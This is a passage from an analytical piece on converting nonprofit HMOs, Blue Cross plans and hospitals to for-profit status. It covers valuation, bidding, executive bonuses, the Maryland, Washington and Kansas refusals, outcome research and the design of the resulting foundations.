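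Health Net had no shareholders to whom a bidder could appeal directly, so its board could refuse a bid more easily than a listed company's board could have. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer* reported that the department said it could not make the board consider any particular bid. The department could still refuse to approve the managers' plan, and in June it asked for a new valuation. Health Net raised its figure to $127 million, still less than half of Qual-Med's offer. In the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Chief Tackles New Job, HMO Buyout Plan* (1991), the new corporations commissioner, Thomas Sayles, said he would either reject the deal or accept it "on terms I find acceptable".

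Sayles approved a conversion in early 1992 on very different terms. The foundation received $75 million at once, a promise of another $225 million plus interest over 15 years, and 80 percent of Health Net's shares. The managers bought the other 20 percent for $1.5 million. The managers' shares had all the votes, and the foundation's shares would gain votes only when it sold them. The foundation could sell no more than a fifth of its holding in the first three years.

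A price of $1.5 million for 20 percent of Health Net's shares valued all of them at $7.5 million. This low valuation had some basis on paper, because the new company owed the foundation $300 million, as much as the best outside bidder had offered for the whole business. That seemed to leave little for shareholders.

Within six months, Qual-Med had shown how wrong that was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Qual-Med Sues to Acquire 73% of Health Net* (1992), Qual-Med offered the managers $21 million in cash, plus preferred stock with a face value of $50 million, for the stake that had cost them $1.5 million. It also claimed to have a contract to buy the foundation's shares for about $400 million, which the foundation denied. Some of the managers' gain was presumably a premium for control, since they held all the votes. Sayles had obtained most of the company's future value for the charity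 but left the managers with control, which was valuable in itself.

Bell calculated that the executives' shares were worth about $315 million by April 1996. Greaves had paid $300,000 for shares that were worth $31 million by then. The foundation had between $800 million and $900 million, which Bell described as eight to nine times Health Net's original offer, but that comparison includes four years of growth. Two of the foundation's executives wrote for Grantmakers In Health in 2000 that its initial assets were three times the company's first figure, largely because of public scrutiny. Three times is the better measure of what the scrutiny achieved at the outset, though it leaves out most of what the shares turned out to be worth.

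### Taking part of the price in shares

With a fixed price, the two sides must agree on a value when they know least about it. If the price is too low, the buyer keeps the whole difference. A charity that also holds 80 percent of the shares recovers 80 percent of that difference without proving that the appraiser was wrong. Consumers Union and Community Catalyst recommended a mix of cash and stock wherever the new company planned to issue shares, as health insurers usually did and hospitals did not. California's Blue Cross foundations received much of their $3.2 billion this way, and the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI Group works on the same principle.

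In exchange, the charity bears risks that a cash sale would have ended. Much of its endowment depends on one company, and HMO shares could lose a tenth or more of their value in a day, as they did in August 1991. If the charity sells its shares quickly, it escapes that risk but gives up the later gains that were the reason for taking shares. Because of Sayles's limit on sales, the California Wellness Foundation could not sell quickly during its first three years.

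A charity with a minority or non-voting stake also depends on people it cannot replace. Health Net issued more shares after the conversion, and within months the foundation's stake fell from 80 to 73 percent while the managers' stake rose from 20 to 27 percent. The charity behind Hilton Head Hospital in South Carolina kept 20 percent of a joint venture with Tenet. According to GAO, the charity later disposed of its stake, partly because it could not get the venture to distribute any profits. Equity therefore protects a charity best when it comes with votes, a right to sell, and some protection against dilution.

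### Bidding and break-up fees in Colorado

An open auction avoids much of the argument over multiples and discount rates, because buyers back their estimates with money. It also captures the premium buyers will pay for control. Governing's account of Colorado's experience shows that even limited competition can raise the price considerably.

Before its Blue Cross plan was sold, Colorado passed a law that committed the plan's charitable assets to a new foundation, Caring for Colorado. The plan was struggling financially, and while the state was holding hearings to determine its full market value, its managers agreed to sell it to Anthem. Negotiations replaced the hearings, and Anthem first pledged $100 million. After WellPoint and others showed interest, Anthem raised its offer and eventually matched a rival's bid of $155 million. Jack Ehnes, the state's former insurance commissioner, thought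 bidding probably gave a better idea of a company's value than hearings or a theoretical audit.

Even $155 million was probably too low, because the plan had already signed a contract that required it to pay Anthem large fees if it withdrew from the sale. A rival buyer would take on that debt, so a higher bid made sense only if the rival valued the business at more than Anthem's price plus the fees. Governing says that the fees ultimately dissuaded other buyers but does not give their size.

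Break-up fees are common in company sales and have a legitimate use, since few buyers will spend money investigating a business if another buyer can outbid them. But when a charity agrees to one before anyone has tested the price, the fee discourages the bids that would have shown what the business was worth. A reviewer who waits until the parties have signed may be too late to get competing bids.

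Bidding can also fail when directors aren't told about the offers. Tower describes a dispute over the sale of a half interest in four nonprofit hospitals. Two former directors alleged that board members had not been told the final price, and one alleged that the board never heard about a higher offer from another buyer.

### GAO's 14 hospitals

GAO's 1997 study is the most detailed account of how hospital boards set prices before states required them to justify their decisions. GAO chose 14 hospitals in six states from lists of acquisitions it obtained from three chains, Columbia/HCA, Tenet and Quorum. It wanted the sample to include both outright sales and joint ventures, places with several conversions, and deals that had endowed foundations. It warned that the results could not be generalised to the country, any state or any of the chains.

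Thirteen of the 14 hospitals hired outside consultants to value them. The other, Lloyd Noland in Alabama, did its own valuation and hired a firm for a fairness opinion. Bankers applied multiples of 5 to 10 to six of the hospitals. The three chains said they had not used the sellers' consultants for these valuations, but all three had used some of those firms for unrelated business. A consultant might therefore have hoped for future work from the buyer as well as the seller.

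The prices ranged from about $16 million to $212 million. One joint venture, Arlington in Virginia, had no negotiated price because Columbia/HCA contributed three hospitals instead of cash. Eight hospitals disclosed their valuations.

| Hospital | Valuation (millions) | Price (millions) | More than one bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolinas | $55–60 | $77.5 | Yes |
| Good Samaritan | $140–160 | $176.5 | Yes |
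| Hilton Head | $19–30 | $31.3 | Yes |
| John Randolph | $37 | $53.0 | No |
| Mary Black | $56 | $61.4 | Yes |
| Mercy Baptist | $188–267 | $212.3 | Yes |
| The Retreat | $14 | $17.0 | Yes |
| Tulane | $120–135 | $165.0 | No |

Seven of the eight hospitals sold for more than the top of their valuation. GAO explained that the valuations were benchmarks for negotiation and did not represent fair market value, though boards accused of selling too cheaply often cited results like these. The two hospitals with a single bidder sold for 43 and 22 percent above their valuations, a larger margin than at most of the hospitals with several bidders. Buyers without competition seem unlikely to have been the most generous, so the simpler explanation is that the valuations were low, but eight hospitals are too few to be sure.

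GAO's summary says eight of the 14 hospitals received several bids, but its detailed list shows seven. Only four invited bids through a formal request for proposals, the method the Internal Revenue Service recommended for finding fair market value. Jacksonville, a city-owned hospital in Alabama, considered only Quorum, which had managed it under contract for eight years.

Two hospitals turned down the highest bid. Hilton Head preferred Tenet for its financial stability and its approach to patient care, among other reasons. The Retreat, in Virginia, sold to Columbia/HCA for $3 million less than another bidder offered, because that bidder had no strengths to offset the hospital's weaknesses. Consumers Union and Community Catalyst accepted that a board could do this in theory, but only if it quantified the benefits that justified the lower price. At The Retreat, the extra $3 million could have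 mattered a great deal, because the sale left nothing for charity after the hospital's debts were paid.

A later study, *Are Nonprofits Efficient?* (Gertler and Kuan, 2004), compared the sale prices of hospitals and concluded that the market for them was competitive, so nonprofits did not sell to for-profit buyers too cheaply. This is a reason not to generalize from the HMO cases, in which managers often bought from the charity they ran. But a competitive market doesn't guarantee a fair price in a particular sale, especially one with a single bidder.

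GAO did not try to judge whether the 14 hospitals it studied got fair market value, and it would have struggled to do so. Six hospitals refused to disclose their valuations, and only four of the other eight provided supporting documents. Most buyers and sellers would not provide their complete contracts or proof of the proceeds, citing confidentiality agreements.

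## Deciding whether to approve, set conditions or refuse

Even when the price is fair, a reviewer has to examine how the managers negotiated the conversion and how it will affect the public. The managers may have accepted a lower price in exchange for jobs or bonuses, and the new owner may raise premiums by more than the charity will ever spend. Between 2002 and 2004, insurance commissioners in Kansas, Maryland and Washington State each refused to let a Blue Cross plan become for-profit. By then, 16 plans had converted, according to The Spokesman-Review.

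### How a reviewer tests a deal

Maryland's conversion law lets the insurance commissioner approve a deal only after finding that it is in the public interest, so the companies have to prove their case. Washington had no conversion law for insurers in 2004, so its commissioner relied on laws about takeovers of insurers, which require approval unless a hearing establishes one of the listed reasons for refusal. This difference matters most when experts disagree or evidence is missing, because in Maryland an unresolved doubt is a reason to refuse.

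To test whether the price is fair to the charity, a reviewer compares it with an independent valuation and reconstructs the bidding to establish who could bid, what the seller told each bidder, and whether the board knew what the company was worth. To find self-dealing, the reviewer lists every payment that executives will receive only if the deal closes, and asks whether the buyer would otherwise have paid that money to the charity. The effect on the public is harder to test because it hasn't happened yet. Reviewers usually compare the buyer's premiums, benefits and payments to doctors with the seller's, then ask whether competitors or regulators could stop the buyer from exploiting its position.

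Hearings and published documents help with all three tests. In the CareFirst case, Maryland held 15 days of evidentiary hearings, took more than 100 hours of testimony, collected over 85,000 pages of documents and commissioned ten expert reports. It put the transcripts and reports on its website. Under questioning, witnesses conceded points that no application would have included. For example, WellPoint's investment bankers criticised the state's valuation methods, then admitted they had used the same methods to advise WellPoint's board.

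Washington let outside groups join the Premera case as parties, with their own experts. Alaska, which reviewed the same conversion, gave such groups only a limited role. Alaska's insurance director stopped discussing the substance of the case with the staff investigating it, so that she would judge their evidence at the hearing along with the company's.

### CareFirst's auction

CareFirst ran the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In January 2002 it applied to convert and sell itself to WellPoint, by then a national company, for $1.3 billion. It argued that it needed capital and greater size to compete with national insurers. Its consultants at Accenture and its bankers at Credit Suisse First Boston had advised the board that it could not stay as it was. CareFirst also advertised what Maryland could do with the money, such as opening clinics and insuring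 the poor.

Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, refused the application on 5 March 2003. In the report issued with his order, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) found the business case weak. CareFirst had almost three times the market share of its nearest competitor in Maryland, and its own experts agreed that it could pay for its investments other than mergers. Accenture had recommended acquisitions within CareFirst's home market, but the board never considered that antitrust law might prohibit them. Accenture's advice was also not very independent, because CareFirst had already stated that its goal was to grow through mergers when it invited consultants to bid for the work in 1999.

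The bidding was worse. The board obtained no valuation before bidding began, so it could not tell whether an offer was reasonable. The board later relied on a fairness opinion from the bank that had brokered the deal, and most of the bank's $13 million fee depended on finding the price fair.

CareFirst invited two bidders, WellPoint and Trigon, a for-profit Blue Cross company in Virginia. Trigon opened with the higher offer, but CareFirst told it that seats on the merged company's board were important. Trigon raised its offer from three seats to five but did not raise its price. It had been willing to pay more, but nobody asked it to. WellPoint bid less at first, received guidance to go higher, and stopped when it matched Trigon. CareFirst wanted the two prices to be similar so that it could negotiate about other things, including bonuses and the role of its chief executive, William Jews.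 Trigon lost partly because it would not have made Jews chairman and chief executive of the combined company.

CareFirst left Anthem out of the bidding, so it never found out what Anthem would have paid. It also rejected a merger with Highmark, a nonprofit plan in Pennsylvania, because Highmark had not converted to a for-profit. That merger would have given CareFirst more of the scale it wanted than Trigon could.

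Jews's answer was that regulators would make sure CareFirst received fair value. Larsen disagreed, reasoning that an appraiser can detect an inadequate price but only competing buyers can show how much more the company might fetch. In August 2002 the state's appraiser, the Blackstone Group, valued CareFirst by four methods, and each gave a range that began above WellPoint's $1.3 billion offer. By February 2003 insurers' share prices had fallen and CareFirst had lowered its own projections, so Blackstone reduced its estimate to between $1.45 billion and $1.65 billion. WellPoint had meanwhile raised its offer to $1.37 billion, all in cash. That was still $80 million below the bottom of Blackstone's range, which Larsen treated as a minimum because the auction had been so poor.

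### Executive pay as a ground for refusal

The original deal gave CareFirst's executives $68 million in bonuses and incentives. WellPoint acknowledged that it would have been willing to pay this money for the company, so in effect it came out of the charity's share. Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) reports that the executives stood to make $119 million, which presumably includes other payments. The package included a "merger incentive" plan to keep managers until the sale closed. The board adopted this plan in December 2001, after it had already signed the agreement with WellPoint.

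Maryland already prohibited private inurement. When details of the bonuses came out in March 2002, the legislature added a stricter rule that bars officers and directors from receiving anything as a result of a conversion except pay for continuing to work for the new owner.

The older rule protects the charity's money, so it does not apply if a buyer pays executives from funds that the charity would never have received. The new rule also protects the executives' judgment. If one bidder offers $1.4 billion and another offers $1.3 billion plus $10 million for the chief executive, the chief executive has a strong reason to recommend the second bid, even though the charity would receive $100 million less.

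In January 2003 CareFirst and WellPoint withdrew the merger incentives and added roughly the same amount to the price. Eight executives also gave up their severance pay, but WellPoint promised them "retention bonuses" of exactly the same size. For William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, that meant three times his salary plus part of his annual bonus. The executives would receive the money after two years with WellPoint, or sooner if it dismissed them without cause.

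CareFirst's lawyers argued that payments meant to keep people in their jobs were, by definition, pay for continued employment. Larsen rejected this because the executives would already receive salaries, annual bonuses and stock for their work at WellPoint. The retention money depended on the merger closing, and they could collect it even if they were dismissed. He concluded that the bonuses broke the 2002 rule, and that violation alone required him to refuse the deal.

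The evidence on private inurement was less clear, because CareFirst's experts called the pay reasonable and the state's consultant, Jay Angoff, disagreed. Larsen did not have to decide who was right, because CareFirst had to show that no part of the charity's wealth would reach its officers, and it had not done so.

A rule this strict can make it harder to keep managers, who may leave during a review that takes years, and a buyer has a legitimate interest in keeping people who know the business. But a board can pay managers to stay through the review whether or not regulators approve the sale, whereas CareFirst's payments rewarded them only if the sale went through.

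Larsen could have approved the deal on condition that the executives gave up the bonuses. He explained in his report that this would not have been enough, because the bonuses had probably influenced the choice of buyer and the arguments for selling at all, and giving them up would not undo that. A new auction was also unlikely to succeed, since Anthem had bought Trigon and the controversy might deter other buyers.

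### The board's view of its mission

Under its articles of incorporation, CareFirst's Maryland plan existed to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, testified that his responsibilities were the same as those of WellPoint's chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, who answered to shareholders. Daniel Altobello, the chairman of CareFirst's board, said that to him the company was "not really nonprofit". Minutes from October 1999 describe CareFirst as "not the insurer of last resort" and record that it was abandoning unprofitable business.

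Larsen accepted that a nonprofit insurer must cover its costs and build reserves, and that its daily operations will resemble a commercial company's. He objected to the board adopting a commercial company's goals. The board had never asked how conversion would affect policyholders, or how nearby nonprofit plans were managing. In Pennsylvania, Blue Cross plans, some of them smaller than CareFirst, subsidised coverage for individuals while their surpluses grew.

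The report's best example is FreeState, an HMO that CareFirst closed while keeping another HMO, BlueChoice, open in the same market. CareFirst could have moved all of FreeState's members to BlueChoice, but it required them to pass a new medical screening, and thousands who had become ill since joining failed. CareFirst offered those members a policy with high deductibles from its open-enrolment programme, which grew from 3,853 members in 2000 to 5,828 in 2001. This was legal at the time, but the legislature closed the loophole at its next session.

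The episode both supports and weakens the case against conversion. The board had neglected the charity's purpose, which was a good reason to distrust its decision to sell. But if CareFirst already behaved like a for-profit company, a sale would change less for its members. The report concedes that WellPoint might have left CareFirst's customers no worse off, and a footnote adds that this was especially true given that CareFirst had been imitating its for-profit competitors.

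Larsen could not settle the question because WellPoint refused to disclose its pricing, its rules for accepting applicants or what it paid doctors, even after the state offered to keep the information confidential. WellPoint answered that it would obey Maryland law and that its membership in California had grown since its own conversion. Larsen inferred that the missing records might have shown harm. He still called the risk to policyholders a "troubling, but not disabling, concern" that might not have justified refusal by itself.

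### What Maryland's legislature did next

WellPoint did not appeal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003). The legislature responded to Larsen's findings within months. Capital News Service reports that a new law barred CareFirst from converting for five years, replaced its board and set up an oversight committee. The law also ordered the insurance commissioner and the attorney general's office to determine whether the conduct Larsen described was illegal, according to Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 2003* (2003).

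The governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers would appoint a nine-member committee to nominate the new Maryland directors. The law also limited compensation and gave CareFirst duties such as supporting health programmes for uninsured people. These details come from an order by the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2003), which opposed the law. A federal court modified the law in June, and in October Lawrence Mirel, the District's insurance commissioner, told CareFirst and its affiliates to ignore it, arguing that Maryland had no right to control the District's plan.

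The reform went further than a refusal, which would have left the same directors in charge of the company. It also showed that one state has limited authority over a nonprofit that operates in several.

### Premera's case for converting

Premera Blue Cross insured people in Washington and Alaska. Unlike CareFirst, it had no buyer. In September 2002 it proposed to become a for-profit company, give all its initial stock to two new foundations and raise $100 million to $150 million by selling additional shares to the public. The foundations would sell their shares over time for an estimated $500 million to $700 million and spend the money on public health.

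Premera had a better argument for more capital than CareFirst did. Regulators measure an insurer's capital against the risks it carries, and Premera's ratio was among the lowest of all Blue Cross plans. In 2002 it was 406 percent, not far above the 375 percent at which the plans' national association begins closer monitoring. Premera also said that investors' money would pay for better services and let it grow while staying independent.

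Mike Kreidler, Washington's insurance commissioner, refused Premera's application to convert on 15 July 2004. The Washington Court of Appeals upheld his order in 2006, and its decision, *Premera v. Kreidler*, gives the reasons. Premera's capital ratio had risen to 433 percent in a year without any new stock, even while the company spent heavily on trying to convert. Its executives had no specific list of uses for the money that new stock would raise, most of which would first go into bonds paying 4 percent. They also testified that Premera was financially sound and could meet its goals as a nonprofit.

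Kreidler doubted that conversion would preserve Premera's independence. WellPoint and Anthem, which were about to merge, had bought all the Blue Cross plans that had become for-profit companies except New York's. Premera said it had no plans to be acquired but would not rule it out.

### When all the stock is less than full value

Premera first told regulators that it would give the foundations its full fair market value. After the state's consultants found that restrictions on the stock would reduce its worth, the company said that it had not intended to give full value and had no obligation to. It compared the stock to a house given away with a mortgage on it, where the recipients are entitled to the value left after the debt.

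The restrictions were extensive:

- The foundations had to reduce their combined holding below 80 percent within a year, 50 percent within three years, 20 percent within five and 5 percent within ten, whatever the share price.
- They had to put nearly all their votes into a trust, where the new company's "independent" directors would usually cast them.
- An employee of a customer that supplied as much as $56 million of Premera's revenue could count as independent.
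- Each foundation could propose candidates for one board seat, but the company's board could reject them.
- The foundations could not use the money for any activity likely to harm a health insurer, which might have included campaigning for stricter insurance rules.

Premera's experts argued that orderly sales and stable management would make the shares more valuable. Kreidler found the opposite, because a majority owner can normally choose directors and decide when to sell. He also thought that issuing so much additional stock would dilute the foundations' stake. North Carolina's law presumes that all the stock is full value, but terms like Premera's can make the stock worth less.

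Some of the worst terms came from the national association, which requires them for plans that use its trademarks, so Premera could not simply drop them. The association also refused a request from Kreidler's staff to let each foundation vote 5 percent of the stock freely, so the two foundations had to share a single 5 percent.

Washington had a less obvious legal basis than Maryland for demanding fair value. Its conversion law covered only hospitals, and neither Kreidler nor the court decided whether Premera was a charity. Kreidler relied on the company's promises, its articles of incorporation, nonprofit law and the insurance takeover laws. The articles required Premera to distribute its assets to other nonprofits if it dissolved, and the conversion plan included dissolving it. A state can therefore insist on full value without proving that the insurer is a charity, which Texas failed to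 do in its own Blue Cross case.

### Predicting premiums

Another reason Kreidler refused was that he expected premiums to rise. Two economists disagreed about how much power Premera had to raise them. Thomas McCarthy, for the company, treated all health coverage in Washington as one market, in which Premera had a 28 percent share. He said that rivals would quickly expand if Premera charged too much. Keith Leffler, for the state, looked at each type of insurance and each area separately. He found that Premera sold 90 percent of the policies for individuals and small employers in 14 eastern counties.

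Leffler's approach seems more realistic for someone in Spokane who needs insurance. A rival there would have to sign up most of the same doctors, because employers told Leffler they were reluctant to switch to plans without them. Several of McCarthy's examples of successful competitors were also wrong. One had entered the market and then failed, and another was not an insurer.

Even so, Leffler thought that Premera could exploit only a little more of this power, since state rules limited its premiums and it already paid eastern doctors less than western ones. Other witnesses explained how it could get around the rules. If Premera raised prices for small employers in one area, it had to lower them elsewhere, but it could alter a policy slightly and price it as a new product. Premera promised to keep its pricing methods for two years, which PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the state's consultants,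 considered too short. Kreidler found that the promise would have little effect even while it lasted, because the state did not approve premiums for individuals and Premera could get around the promise for small employers by adjusting their benefits.

Operating as a public company would also cost Premera $3.5 million more a year, and by converting it risked losing the special federal deduction for Blue Cross plans. Premera already paid its executives well above what comparable plans paid, and its promise to restrain their pay also lasted only two years.

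In response to all this, Premera pointed to the grants the foundations would make. An expert for the opposing groups calculated that $30 million a year would be about 0.11 percent of all health spending in Washington and Alaska. That comparison is not very informative, since almost any foundation looks small beside a whole health system. The expert's better argument was that if higher premiums caused people to lose their insurance, the foundations might have to spend most of their money replacing it.

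Premera argued on appeal that Kreidler had ignored the benefits, but the court found that he had weighed them and judged them too small. The court did not decide for itself whether premiums would have risen, only whether the evidence could persuade a fair-minded person, and it left disputes between experts to the commissioner. The attempt had cost policyholders $35 million over two years, according to *State rejects Premera Blue Cross' for-profit plan* (Song, 2004).

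### Conditions in Alaska

Alaska's insurance director refused the same proposal as filed, but thought that conditions or amendments could cure its faults. The Alaska Division of Insurance's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Final Order* describes the proposal as unfair to Alaskan policyholders and, in some respects, to the Alaska foundation. But Alaska had trouble attracting insurers, so it had more to gain than Washington from a financially stronger Premera. Premera appealed and opened talks about conditions at the same time, according to Fetters's *Premera appeals decision in Alaska* (2004). The plan depended on both states, so Washington's refusal left those talks with little to achieve.

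Conditions work well for fixing a defect in the contract, such as a low price or a foundation's missing votes, because the parties can rewrite the term before closing. They work less well against incentives that continue after closing. For example, a regulator can freeze a company's pricing methods for two years, but its shareholders will still want higher profits when the freeze ends.

### Kansas and the projected rate increases

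In Kansas the dispute was almost entirely about premiums. The state's Blue Cross plan, a mutual insurer that had settled its charitable obligations in 2000, agreed in 2001 to be bought by Anthem for $190 million. Kathleen Sebelius, then the insurance commissioner, rejected the sale in February 2002. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Sebelius rejects Anthem takeover of Blue Cross-Blue Shield of Kansas*, a legal team from her department, working independently of her, had projected that Anthem would need an extra $248 million in premiums over five years to reach its profit targets, more than it was paying for the company.

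The companies disputed the projection. They said members would notice little beyond a new name and new cards, and that the sale would help secure the plan's long-term finances. The financial argument had some merit. ThinkAdvisor's *Kansas High Court Rejects Anthem Bid* (2003) reports that the plan was paying out about 2 percent more in claims than it collected. Some increase in premiums was therefore likely under any owner. But the state estimated that Anthem's increases would be at least 6 percentage points higher by 2005 than those of an independent plan.

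A state judge overturned the refusal a few months later, and the companies told the Kansas Supreme Court that Sebelius had claimed powers the legislature never gave her. In August 2003 the court upheld her order, deferring to her reading of the law. It said that a commissioner need not wait for likely harm to appear "before locking the barn door", in a passage that the Washington court later quoted.

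### What happened to premiums and care after conversions

The three commissioners were predicting the effects of conversion. Researchers have since compared outcomes in places where insurers or hospitals converted with outcomes elsewhere, though most of this work came too late to help the commissioners.

The best-known early study was Mark Hall and Christopher Conover's *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility, Affordability, and the Public Interest* (2003). Hall and Conover interviewed regulators and industry experts, and both sides' evidence in the Premera case drew on their study. The Washington Court of Appeals quotes them as saying that for-profit Blue Cross plans generally spent five to ten percentage points less of their premiums on medical claims than nonprofit plans did. They also found that conversion foundations typically spent only a few tens of dollars a year per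 Blue Cross subscriber, mostly on research, advocacy and education.

Conversion may not have caused the gap in medical spending. Plans that converted may already have had lower ratios, or may have sold more individual policies, which cost more to administer. A lower ratio also does not necessarily mean a higher profit. In Schramm's figures for 1997 to 2000, converted plans kept a smaller share of revenue as profit than nonprofits did. Interviews are more useful for explaining how a conversion might harm subscribers than for measuring whether it did.

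Leemore Dafny's *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019) used a stronger design. It compared employers' premiums before and after Blue Cross conversions, in 28 local markets across 11 states, with premiums in places where no plan converted. Where the converting plan had a large market share, it and its rivals raised premiums afterwards. Medicaid enrolment also rose in those markets, which is consistent with some people losing or giving up private insurance.

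In the dispute with Leffler, McCarthy expected competitors to hold down a for-profit Premera's prices, but rivals in the concentrated markets Dafny studied raised their own. Because plans chose to convert, the study may have missed differences between their markets and others. Premiums for employers also may not predict those for individuals, and Kreidler was mainly concerned about individuals and small firms. The study is still much better evidence than a consultant's forecast of one company's profit targets.

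For hospitals the results are more reassuring. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, matched 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not, and compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Joynt and colleagues found no significant difference in the change in death rates among Medicare patients, in how often hospitals followed recommended treatments, or in the share of patients who were poor, Black or Hispanic.

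Two years may be too short for a new owner to close a clinic or reduce staff, and an average over 237 hospitals can hide serious harm at a few. The study also could not show whether the hospitals charged private insurers more, because Medicare sets its own prices.

The kind of buyer may also matter. Sneha Kannan, Joseph Dov Bruch and Zirui Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 others. Complications such as falls and bloodstream infections rose by about 25 percent at the acquired hospitals relative to the others. Some hospitals that private equity firms buy are already for-profit, so this is evidence about private equity ownership more than about conversion.

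These studies do not support a general presumption that for-profit ownership makes care worse or insurance more expensive. They support Kreidler's decision to look at Premera's share of each local market, and suggest that an insurer with a small share could convert with less risk to its subscribers. For a hospital, a reviewer has more reason to worry about particular services, such as emergency care in a town with no alternative, than about overall death rates.

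A reviewer can also compare a likely rise in premiums with what the new foundation would spend. WellPoint planned to lower CareFirst's ratio of medical spending to premiums by 1.1 percent. CareFirst's revenue was $6.7 billion in 2002, according to the Maryland State Archives, so the change could have been worth up to about $74 million a year. Maryland's consultants expected a $1 billion endowment to provide $40 million to $47 million a year. At the same rate, the full $1.37 billion price would provide $55 million to $64 million. The comparison is rough because not all the revenue came from premiums and some of the improvement might have come from avoiding waste. WellPoint's records from states where it had already bought plans would have allowed a better estimate, but they were among those it refused to provide.

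## Setting up the foundation that receives the proceeds

After approving a conversion, a state must still decide where the proceeds go. They usually go to a new grant-making charity, called a conversion foundation. Its founders must decide what it may pay for, who will run it, whether it gets cash or shares, and which tax rules it will follow. Mistakes in these decisions can last for decades, because a foundation has no shareholders or voters who can replace its board.

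### Foundation, medical schools or state budget

Virginia took $175 million from its Blue Cross plan, Trigon, in 1996 and did not require a foundation. Accounts differ on how the state spent the money. Bell wrote in The American Prospect that it covered a shortfall in the education budget, Governing mentions debt relief, and Managed Care's *Health plan foundations how well are they spending money* says it went to the general operating budget. All three may be partly right, since money in a general fund is hard to trace. According to Bell, the sum was not based on an independent valuation and was probably far too low.

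In Wisconsin, the Blue Cross plan gave the proceeds to the state's two largest medical schools. Governing puts the gift at $250 million. Managed Care puts it at $600 million and says the money passed through a foundation set up for the purpose. If the gift included shares, a rise in their price between the two reports may explain the difference. The schools already had staff and research programmes, and the money stayed in health. But a medical school has its own priorities, which may have little to do with people who can't afford insurance. The plan also chose the recipients without a public hearing.

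New York's 2002 law for Empire Blue Cross sent 95 percent of the proceeds to the state. Managed Care reports that this share was about $1 billion and was for raises for unionised health workers, in a year when Governor George Pataki was running for a third term. Consumers Union and others sued. In 2005 the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, upheld the law, ruling that the state could take the money if it spent it on health. The new foundation got the other 5 percent. Managed Care puts that at $50 million but, in the same article, lists the foundation's assets at $270 million a few years later, so either the first figure was too low or the endowment grew unusually fast.

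There is a reasonable case for giving the money to the state. Taxpayers helped build these plans through tax exemptions, and legislators, unlike foundation trustees, answer to voters. A state could also put a whole $1 billion into an urgent need, whereas a foundation with $1 billion that pays out 5 percent a year has $50 million a year for grants and running costs. Even the raises in New York had a plausible link to health, since better pay helps hospitals keep staff.

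But a state that expects to receive the money has a reason to approve the deal. New York's legislature decided both whether Empire could convert and how much of the proceeds the state would get. The money may also add nothing to health spending, because a state can put $1 billion of proceeds into health programmes and cut its usual contribution by the same amount. The plans also had federal tax exemptions and start-up money from hospitals and charities, so state taxpayers were not the only contributors. A law could forbid the state from cutting its existing health spending, but it would not remove the conflict of interest, which seems the best reason to prefer an independent foundation.

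Disputes over the proceeds can continue after the foundation is created. Around 2007 Missouri's governor, Matt Blunt, pressed the $1.2 billion Missouri Foundation for Health to give $51 million a year to underfunded state programmes, arguing that its assets belonged to taxpayers. If the foundation paid out 5 percent of its assets each year, this would have taken about 85 percent of that payout. The foundation refused. Legislators had already tried twice to put it under the governor's control. The foundation did sometimes choose to fill gaps in public spending, for example by providing $13 million for equipment at 85 county health departments.

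In California, a bill to pool the assets of all the health conversion foundations in one public foundation passed the Assembly in the mid-1990s but failed in the Senate. Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the California Wellness Foundation, recalled the bill in an essay for Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders. They objected even to the term "conversion foundation" because it encouraged people to think of the assets as public. They argued that California law treats such a foundation like any other charity once it exists, so the public should comment before the state approves the conversion. They were defending their own independence, but their argument is also a good reason to get the foundation's design right at the start.

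### How broadly to define health

The closest purpose under cy pres for an insurer's foundation could be subsidising insurance, as Schramm wanted in Maryland, or it could be almost anything that improves health. Most foundations have chosen a broad purpose. New Hampshire's Endowment for Health adopted the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes social well-being. The California Wellness Foundation gives a $25,000 prize to people who work against violence. A very small foundation in Oregon bought a washing machine for a bedridden woman.

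The main argument for a broad purpose is that foundations are too small to do an insurer's job. At a 5 percent payout, California's $3.2 billion would provide about $160 million a year, which would not insure many people in so large a state. But a small grant can sometimes give people access to much larger sums. Managed Care describes an $11 million project by the two California foundations that replaced several 28-page applications for public benefits with a half-hour computer check, so that families could get help they were already entitled to.

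A foundation risks drifting away from health altogether. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Health-Conversion Funds Hold $16-Billion in Assets* (2000) reports complaints from citizens' groups that too much money was going to causes such as the arts. In the survey it describes, 70 percent of the foundations gave at least half their grants to health, so a substantial minority apparently gave less. Some of the difference comes from how the survey classified grants, because it counted education separately even when a grant might have served both health and education.

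Founders can limit this drift by writing restrictions into the articles of incorporation. Ferris and Graddy's *Health Philanthropy in California* (2001), a study funded by the California Endowment, found specific limits on programmes in the articles of 85 percent of the conversion foundations it reviewed. Many could also work only in certain places. After the attorney general's office became involved in hospital conversions, the restrictions tied grants to what the old hospital had done. An attorney general can enforce a narrow purpose more easily than a vague one. But a narrow purpose becomes outdated sooner, and a foundation that can pay only for care at one hospital may need a court's help if the hospital closes.

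### Who sits on the board

The 1994 plan would have put Blue Cross of California directors in charge of the foundation. They knew the health system and could have started quickly, but some might have remained loyal to WellPoint. At the public meeting that December, critics asked for safeguards against grants that would benefit the company and for more directors from minority groups. Blue Cross answered that a third of the board already came from minorities, according to the Los Angeles Times.

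During this dispute, the national Blue Cross association announced new rules that, according to Bell in The American Prospect, sought to give a plan's former directors a supermajority on the foundation's board and control over sales of its stock. The association could enforce the rules by withdrawing the Blue Cross name. Mendoza criticised them but could not get them changed significantly.

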